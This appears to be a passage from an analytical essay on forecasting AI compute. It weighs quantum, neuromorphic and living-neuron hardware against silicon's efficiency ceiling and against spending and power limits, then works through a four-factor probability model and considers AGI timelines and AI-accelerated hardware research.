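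The same history shows why such a method would struggle to get a chance. Hooker cites a 2019 estimate that a new generation of chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop. Hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years. Designers therefore design chips for workloads they expect to last. Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but demand was too low to fund the next version.

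GPUs escaped this trap because gamers were already paying for them. Quantum computers might find customers in chemistry, and living neurons already have some in drug research, but neither market is nearly as large as video games. The hardware lottery is therefore a good reason to keep some probability on other substrates over the long run, but it gives little reason to expect one soon.

### Recent gains in cost and efficiency

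Accelerators are still improving quickly. Epoch AI divided the combined computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money spent on them. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year after inflation (plausible range 36% to 66%), doubling about every 1.7 years. Cotra assumed a doubling every 2.5 years, or 32% growth a year.

Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. But from Nvidia's P100 of 2016 to its GB300 of 2025, performance per dollar rose about 37-fold, which is also a doubling every 1.7 years. These figures use peak speeds from specifications.

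Energy efficiency has grown a little more slowly. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that it doubles about every two years. Part of that growth came from design changes that chip-makers can make only once. The first TPU could perform about 1.2 trillion 8-bit operations per joule at its maximum power. Ten years later, a B200 performs about 5 trillion, which is four times as many, whereas growth of 40% a year would have given 29 times as many. The comparison is rough because the B200 is far more flexible and its arithmetic is more complicated, but it suggests that some of the rapid progress in GPUs came from catching up with more specialised designs.

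### Landauer's limit and the ceiling for CMOS

In 1961 Landauer showed that erasing information must release heat:

minimum energy to erase one bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero. At 300 degrees, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A B200 uses 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one 16-bit operation, about 140 million times as much.

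Ordinary circuits routinely erase information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so when it outputs 0, nobody can tell which of the other three combinations went in. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that the only way round the limit is reversible computing, in which the inputs can always be reconstructed from the outputs. Reversible computing also needs circuits that recover their energy instead of releasing it as heat. CMOS chips would need a substantial redesign to work this way.

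Ho and colleagues estimated how close ordinary CMOS chips could get to Landauer's minimum. A transistor needs roughly 10 to 100 times that minimum to switch reliably. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, and about 30 of them switch in each operation. On a real chip, control circuits and other overheads could raise that to 3,000. The chip must also charge the wires between transistors, which today probably takes more energy than the switching.

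Combining these gave their ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A multiplication's energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so the ceiling for 16-bit operations is 16 times lower, at 2.9 × 10¹⁴. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way. The table shows how long chips would take to improve from the B200's efficiency to the ceiling, at Rahman's rate and at the slower rate Ho and colleagues quote for GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic.

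| Ceiling, 16-bit operations per joule | Room above the B200 | Years, doubling every 2 years | Years, doubling every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10¹³ (low) | 24 times | 9 | 12 |
| 2.9 × 10¹⁴ (central) | 120 times | 14 | 19 |
| 1.5 × 10¹⁵ (high) | 590 times | 18 | 25 |

Counting from 2025, silicon would reach its limit around 2039 to 2044 on the central estimate, and between about 2034 and 2050 across the whole table. Progress would probably slow before then. The industry's 2022 roadmap, which Ho and colleagues used for some of their figures, projected that by 2037 the spacing between transistors would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres and the voltage would fall from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts. Together those changes would cut the energy used by the wires by a factor of only 1.7. Even if the roadmap underestimates these changes, most of the remaining improvement would have to come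 from something other than smaller transistors.

The ceiling also limits how cheap computing can get. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 45 million joules. Even if the chips were free, that would power at most 1.3 × 10²² 16-bit operations at the central ceiling. Cotra's forecast allowed for 10²³ operations per dollar by 2100. CMOS would fall short by a factor of about eight, though 4-bit operations or much cheaper electricity could close the gap.

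### Precision, specialisation and stacking

Chip-makers have three main ways to keep improving chips without making transistors much smaller. These methods bring chips closer to the ceiling without raising it, because the ceiling already assumes 4-bit arithmetic and allows for a highly specialised chip.

Lowering precision is the easiest improvement, but developers have already used much of it. Going from 16 bits to 4 could in theory cut the energy per operation by a factor of 16. In a like-for-like comparison, the same change makes the B200's peak speed four times higher. Going from 4 bits to 2 could cut the energy by another factor of four at most, if models still worked well with only four possible values for each number.

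Specialisation could bring up to about another tenfold saving. Ho and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's H100 has 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Perhaps a third of them are used for the operation, and a bare multiplier would need only about 4,800. But the other transistors let the chip run many kinds of program, and removing them would make it even harder for researchers to try new methods.

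Stacking memory on top of the processor would shorten the wires between them. Fetching a 16-bit number from a separate memory chip takes about 80 trillionths of a joule, more than 500 times the energy of the arithmetic. Stacking would cut this about eightfold if fetching the number then took only as much energy as sending it across a single chip. The saving would be greatest when a model generates text for only a few users.

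Peak operations per second don't measure these gains. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power alone. The capacity estimate accounts for memory and the connections between chips. But stacked chips are hard to cool and need factory capacity that is already scarce. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, advanced packaging and stacked memory limited AI chip production in 2025, while the supply of processors did not.

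### Whether money, power or physics binds first

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.5 by the 1.49-fold annual gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the reported fivefold growth. On a logarithmic scale, better chips contribute about a quarter of that growth.

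Spending cannot grow that fast for long. If it grew 3.5-fold a year, a $1 billion training run in 2026 would be followed by one costing $150 billion in 2030 and one costing $1.8 trillion in 2032. Even the most optimistic investors would probably stop increasing their spending somewhere between the last two figures.

Electricity would run short at about the same time. The computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5-fold a year and their efficiency 1.4-fold, so the electricity they need is growing about 1.8-fold. The Decoder (2026) reported in January that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts. At 1.8-fold growth, they would need about 340 gigawatts by early 2032, roughly 70% of the average electricity use of the United States.

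Companies can overcome some power shortages by paying more for electricity. Electricity is about a tenth of the cost of running a B200, so doubling its price would raise the total by about a tenth, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Money is therefore likely to be the first major limit, around 2030, with power supply causing local delays before then and becoming a more serious limit soon after. The physical limits of CMOS come last, probably in the late 2030s or the 2040s.

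If spending on training levelled off while chips kept improving at today's rate, training compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. Nearly all of that growth would come from cheaper operations, so a cheaper alternative to silicon would make a much bigger difference to AI in the 2030s than it would today.

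## How much weight the alternatives deserve

The three families have reached very different stages, and each has a rough precedent among earlier attempts to replace silicon.

| | Quantum computers | Neuromorphic chips | Living neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity | Small error-corrected calculations, none useful yet | Digital chips run language models with 8 billion weights; analogue chips have run one with about 12 million | Slightly better play at simple games |
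| Workload fit | Poor; no large speedup known for training neural networks | Good for running small models, poor for training and long texts | Unknown; nobody can train a large culture |
| Advantage over silicon | Enormous for code-breaking and some simulations | 2 to 73 times less energy than GPUs on one small language model | None shown on a useful computing task |
| Scale reached | About 1,000 physical qubits, or at most about 100 logical ones | 84 cards running one model | 120 units with up to 96 million neurons |
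| Closest historical case | IBM's Josephson computer | Gallium arsenide | DNA computing |

The qubit counts come from Gershteyn and Alber (2026), in *Quantum Horizon*, a study of the quantum threat to cryptocurrencies.

IBM's Josephson team had working circuits and government funding, but silicon kept improving and the circuits' lead over it shrank. Josephson switches did the same arithmetic as silicon, only faster, so silicon could catch up. That precedent doesn't apply to quantum code-breaking, because no known method would let ordinary chips break RSA-2048. It applies better to AI, where nobody has found a similar quantum advantage. *Lower overhead fault-tolerant building blocks for noisy quantum computers* (2026) makes a more hopeful comparison, to the age of relays and vacuum tubes, and adds that nobody has yet discovered the quantum equivalent of the transistor. But relay and tube computers,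 unlike today's quantum computers, were already doing calculations that their owners needed.

Gallium arsenide was faster than silicon but hard to manufacture, and analogue memory arrays similarly have one attractive feature and several practical problems. But gallium arsenide needed its own wafers and factories, while the newest analogue prototype uses the kind of flash memory that manufacturers already produce for phones.

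DNA and living neurons both use very little energy, but both are slow to load with data and to read. DNA computing failed because the amount of DNA needed grew exponentially with the size of the problem. Neurons have no such barrier, since the human brain thinks with 86 billion of them, but engineers lack a way to build and train anything comparable.

### Surveys and prediction markets

Most published forecasts about these technologies concern quantum computers, and most of those are about code-breaking. For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts, who put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within 15.

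Gershteyn and Alber combined such surveys with a model of hardware progress. The surveys centre on 2038 to 2040 and the model on about 2052. With equal weight on each, the chance of a code-breaking machine is about one in six by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The 2035 figure falls to 8% if the surveys get a quarter of the weight and rises to 24% if they get three-quarters. Gershteyn and Alber say they had no principled reason to prefer either method, so the near-term figure depends heavily on an arbitrary choice.

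People on forecasting sites are a little more optimistic. In mid-2025, the 136 contributors to Metaculus' *When will a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm (or a similar one)* together estimated that a quantum computer would first factor one of a set of code-breaking challenge numbers in March 2035. In February 2026, traders betting play money on Manifold's *In what year will a quantum computer factor the RSA-2048 challenge number?* gave a 32% chance to dates before 2035 and 80% to dates before 2050.

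Government plans point to smaller-scale progress before then. *The NISQ Trap* (2026), a sceptical account of quantum demonstrations, reports that two executive orders of June 2026 committed the US Department of Energy to deploying a scientifically relevant, error-corrected quantum computer by 2028. The department's targets are 150 to 250 logical qubits and 100,000 hard operations, the kind that error correction makes resource-intensive. According to Gershteyn and Alber, breaking Bitcoin's signatures would take 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits and 70 to 90 million hard operations. That is 5 to 10 times the department's target for logical qubits and roughly 800 times its target for hard operations.

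Forecasts that connect new hardware with AI are fewer and harder to interpret. In September 2025, Metaculus showed a 62% chance of "quantum-enhanced machine learning by 2040" in a list beside the question *When will the first 49+ qubit universal quantum computer be constructed?* (2017). Better results on one narrow scientific task would fit the description "quantum-enhanced" without affecting the leading AI systems. Another Metaculus forecast (2022) gave photonic chips a 7% chance of becoming ubiquitous in machine learning by 2030.

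In December 2025, Manifold's small play-money market *Will the first AI Superintelligence be installed on a classical computer* put the probability at 70% for a classical computer, 13% for a quantum computer and 15% for something else. The 13% is hard to defend if superintelligence arrives in the next decade. IonQ plans to build a machine with 80,000 logical qubits by 2030. This is one of the most ambitious roadmaps in *Computer Science Challenges in Quantum Computing* (2026), but the machine would still have far too few qubits to store the weights of GPT-3.

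Specialists in quantum computing seldom name AI as its main use. In the panel discussion *Future of Quantum Computing* (2025), a speaker who had just spent two years on OpenAI's safety team named quantum simulation and code-breaking as the biggest applications.

### A chain of four probabilities

*Transformative AI and Compute* recommends that forecasters estimate the gain from each new kind of hardware and whether it is feasible within a decade. The four questions about every candidate give a way to do this:

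P(success by a given year) = P(works) × P(fits, if it works) × P(cheaper, if it works and fits) × P(at scale in time, if all the others hold)

Each probability assumes that the answer to every earlier question was yes. "Success" means that developers do a large share of the computing for their most capable AI on the new hardware, at a tenth of silicon's cost or less. A smaller saving would be hard to distinguish from ordinary improvements in accelerators. For the same reason, the neuromorphic figures exclude ideas that GPU-makers can copy, so they mostly concern analogue memory.

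The numbers below are illustrative. The range for whether quantum computers work draws on the forecasts for code-breaking machines, and the other numbers are judgements based on the evidence about each technology.

| Family and year | Works | Fits AI | Ten times cheaper | At scale in time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum, 2035 | 10–40% | 1–10% | 10–50% | 5–20% | under 0.01% to 0.4% |
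| Quantum, 2050 | 50–80% | 2–15% | 20–50% | 30–70% | 0.06% to 4% |
| Quantum, 2100 | 80–95% | 5–30% | 30–60% | 80–95% | 1% to 16% |
| Neuromorphic, 2035 | 30–70% | 20–50% | 2–10% | 10–40% | 0.01% to 1.4% |
| Neuromorphic, 2050 | 50–90% | 30–60% | 5–25% | 50–80% | 0.4% to 11% |
| Neuromorphic, 2100 | 60–95% | 40–80% | 10–40% | 80–95% | 2% to 29% |
| Living neurons, 2035 | 1–10% | 1–5% | 1–10% | 1–5% | under 0.01% |
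| Living neurons, 2050 | 5–30% | 1–10% | 2–20% | 10–30% | under 0.01% to 0.2% |
| Living neurons, 2100 | 20–60% | 5–20% | 5–30% | 40–80% | 0.02% to 3% |

For quantum computers in 2050, for example, the high values give 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 4%. Someone who uses these values thinks a large machine will probably exist by then and that it has a 15% chance of suiting the work of leading AI systems.

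Of the three alternatives, neuromorphic chips deserve the most weight because they already run neural networks. Their weakest point is cost. Electricity is such a small part of the cost of an Nvidia B200 GPU that even an analogue chip using no power would have to be far cheaper to make, or far faster for the same price, to cut costs tenfold.

Quantum computers could also help AI indirectly, through better simulations of materials. The table leaves out this benefit because it would reach AI through better silicon or some other device. *Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?* (2025) predicts the first uses relevant to industry in the early 2030s, but describes quantum algorithms as unlikely to replace most calculations in quantum chemistry.

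The smallest results are too low to take literally, because a chance of one in a million would require near certainty that the four questions cover everything important, and they may not. The lowest and highest results are also unlikely views, since they require someone to be pessimistic or optimistic about all four factors at once.

### The least certain factor

For quantum computers, the result depends mostly on workload fit. Suppose a forecaster uses middle values for 2050 of 65% for working, 35% for cost and 50% for scale. The chance of success is then:

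| Chance that quantum computers fit AI's workload | Chance of success by 2050 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 15% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 11% |

Raising the chance that quantum computers work from 50% to 80% multiplies the result by only 1.6. A new record in error correction should therefore barely change an AI forecast, while a proof that quantum computers can train large nonlinear networks in far fewer steps should change it a lot, even if the hardware has not improved.

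The same is true of cost for neuromorphic chips. For living neurons, the ranges for fit and cost are both very wide, because no one can sensibly estimate what a large culture's work would cost until someone knows how to train one.

### Shared causes

The formula gives the wrong answer if a forecaster estimates each factor separately and ignores what they have in common. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an "easy" future, in which AI makes hardware research much simpler and each of the four factors is 90% likely, and an 80% chance of a "hard" future, in which each factor is only 10% likely.

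In the easy future, the chance of success is 0.9⁴, or 66%, and that future alone contributes 13 percentage points to the overall chance. Averaged over both futures, each factor has a 26% chance, and multiplying four of these averages gives only 0.5%, which is too low by a factor of nearly 30.

Dependence can also lower the estimate. AI that helps engineers design analogue chips will help Nvidia's engineers too, so silicon may be much better in a future where the new device works. The cost factor must therefore be the device's estimated advantage over silicon in that future, rather than over today's silicon.

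The three families' chances of success also depend on shared causes. If silicon stalls around 2040, for example, all three become more likely to succeed. If we treat them as independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is between about 0.01% and 2% by 2035, 0.4% and 15% by 2050, and 3% and 42% by 2100. The geometric means of those ranges, about 0.15%, 2.5% and 11%, are reasonable starting points, though the possibility of an easy future is a reason to go somewhat higher.

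### What a hundredfold gain is worth

A forecaster also needs to know how much a success would change. A hundredfold gain in compute is 6.6 doublings, because 2^6.6 is about 100. Its value in years depends on how quickly compute would have doubled anyway:

| Pace without the new hardware | Doubling time | Value of a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, at 10.7-fold a year | 3.5 months | 1.9 years |
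| Compute doubling every six months | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| The world's AI computing capacity | 7 months | 3.9 years |
| Compute doubling every two years | 2 years | 13 years |

The seven-month figure appears in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), a review of the year's evidence. Wiblin also says that the price of a given amount of compute has fallen by about 30% a year over the past decade. At that rate it halves in just under two years, so the last row is close to what would happen if spending stopped growing and only prices improved. In that case, the same invention would be worth about four times as many years of progress as it would if compute were still doubling every six months.

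Few inventions would speed up every part of a computation, though. Suppose a new chip does nine-tenths of the work at a hundredth of the cost, while ordinary accelerators do the rest. Work that used to cost $100 would then cost $10 on the accelerators and 90 cents on the new chip, or about a ninth as much in total. Analogue arrays would probably be limited in this way, because attention calculations would stay on digital circuits.

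A shortage of chips could make a new substrate more valuable than these figures imply. According to Wiblin, the price of renting an H100 had risen 50% between December and July 2026, although the chip dates from 2022. If manufacturers could make the new hardware in other factories, it would add to the supply of computing power as well as lower its price.

The average amount a forecast should move is the value of an alternative multiplied by its probability. A 0.5% chance of gaining 3.3 years moves it by six days, and a 5% chance of gaining 13 years moves it by about eight months. The true effect would usually be zero, so a long-range forecast should show a small chance of much faster growth instead of shifting every date slightly.

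### When AI arrives and how far it goes

If AI first matches human researchers in 2030, a computing substrate that reaches the market in 2045 cannot affect that date. It could still affect how many such AIs companies can run, how fast they work and how capable their successors become. Forecasters therefore need separate estimates of when AI reaches a given level and how far it advances afterwards.

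The shortest current timelines leave almost no room for new hardware to affect when advanced AI arrives, because no alternative to silicon could be in wide use before 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

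These forecasters have changed their views quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November update relies heavily on an estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The estimate comes from METR, a group that measures AI abilities, which would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Because the forecast moved so much on one uncertain estimate, it may well move back.

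Broader panels expect a slower pace. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked whether and when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. If it comes, the experts' median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, gave a median of 2047.

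Combining those medians gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Someone who accepts these figures has reason to consider substrates when forecasting the date, because there is about a 60% chance that AGI arrives after 2050. The effect is still small. If a new substrate has a 5% chance of succeeding by 2050, and its success is unrelated to when AGI arrives, there is about a 3% chance that the substrate succeeds by 2050 and AGI arrives later.

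The date when alternative hardware arrives matters much less for forecasting how far AI will eventually go. Silicon has perhaps a hundredfold improvement in energy efficiency left, and Forethought estimated that physical limits might allow up to another factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings, beyond today's hardware paradigm. A forecast for 2100 that assumes progress stops at silicon's limits could therefore be badly wrong about the amount of AI in the world, even if it gets the date of AGI right.

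Photonic chips, superconducting logic, reversible computing or something nobody has proposed yet could also contribute to those doublings. So the chance that some new substrate matters by 2100 must be higher than the chance that quantum, neuromorphic or biological computing does.

### Could AI shorten the lead times?

The best argument for giving the alternatives more weight is that AI now does part of the research. Transistors and integrated circuits took 12 or 13 years to go from the laboratory to displacing older technology, but humans did that work. Lifland and colleagues use METR's figures to estimate that AI has already made AI progress about 1.7 times as fast. If AI did the same for physics and engineering, forecasts based on past lead times would be too pessimistic.

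The argument is especially good for quantum computers, because their least certain factor is largely a mathematical question. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI, to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for such a result was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI could search for quantum algorithms that train neural networks in far fewer steps. It could also find better classical algorithms, as Tang did for recommendations, or prove that no large speedup exists. Any of these results would help settle the question sooner, but the last two would weaken the case for quantum computers.

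Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest behind, experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast for the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 32%, and AI had reached 94% by September. These errors are a reason to distrust confident claims about what AI cannot speed up. But in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the same benchmark at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Of the results it discusses, only a cybersecurity test came out far above the median forecast.

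AI's progress has come on silicon. If forecasters keep underestimating that progress, AI will reach each milestone sooner than they predict, and new hardware will have less time to affect when AI gets there.

*Introducing Majorana 2*, Microsoft's account of its latest topological chip, gives a detailed example of AI used in hardware research. Before a tetron can compute, engineers have to set hundreds of parameters to reach the right state and then measure it, and each of these steps takes a person weeks. Microsoft says an AI agent shortened the cycle "by orders of magnitude". The agent adjusts many voltages in parallel and continuously maps the conditions. An earlier attempt with older machine-learning methods had failed. Another agent searched fabrication data and found an uncalibrated temperature sensor.

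According to the same account, AI contributed less to the most important change in Majorana 2, the switch from aluminium to lead. That research took years and began long before such agents existed. Microsoft used AI to help manage the manufacturing of the new device, and says a scientist always makes the decisions. It also launched the AI product on the same day, and published no comparison with a team working without the agents. Microsoft says it has halved its original timeline for a working quantum computer, to 2029. Faster measurements are a plausible and useful gain, but they do not show that AI halved that timeline. The chip has only 12 qubits, and commercial use would need millions, according to 虎嗅网's *微软发布Majorana 2量子芯片* (2026), a Chinese commentary.

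AI may also make it easier to adapt software to new chips. In November 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model had got Claude running on chips from AMD, Nvidia's rival, in three days. The model wrote nearly all the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, with almost no human help. Software was one of the main obstacles to competing with GPUs, so this is good news for every new kind of chip. But AMD's GPUs do the same matrix arithmetic in silicon as Nvidia's, while nobody knows what program a quantum computer or a culture of neurons would need to run in place of Claude.

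Fabrication and physical experiments are harder to speed up. Wiblin says the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year, even with record demand. At that rate, the number doubles every 3.8 years. Experiments with neurons are even harder to speed up, because an organoid can take a year to mature, and an AI that designs a better experiment still has to wait for the cells.

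Even if AI speeds up research, slower steps limit how soon a new chip could arrive. Suppose a chip would normally take four years of research and design, four of experiments and four of factory construction. If AI made the research and design ten times faster and the experiments twice as fast, but could not speed up construction, the total would fall from 12 years to 6.4. Making the research and design instantaneous would save only about another five months.

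Analogue memory already exists as a laboratory device, so a lead time of six or seven years would allow wide use by about 2033. But even if manufacturers were certain to reach full scale in time, the high estimate for neuromorphic chips in 2035 would rise only from 1.4% to 3.5%, because the chips would still have to suit leading AI systems and cost a tenth as much as silicon. AI-designed accelerators would make that cost target harder to meet.

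AI might eventually also run the laboratories and build the factories, which would speed up even the slow steps. But by then it would probably have passed most of the milestones that forecasters are trying to date. Research by AI is therefore a strong reason to expect new substrates to arrive sooner after AGI, but only a weak reason to expect them to bring AGI forward. Allowing for such research, reasonable estimates of the chance that at least one of the three families succeeds are about 0.5% by 2035, 5% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.
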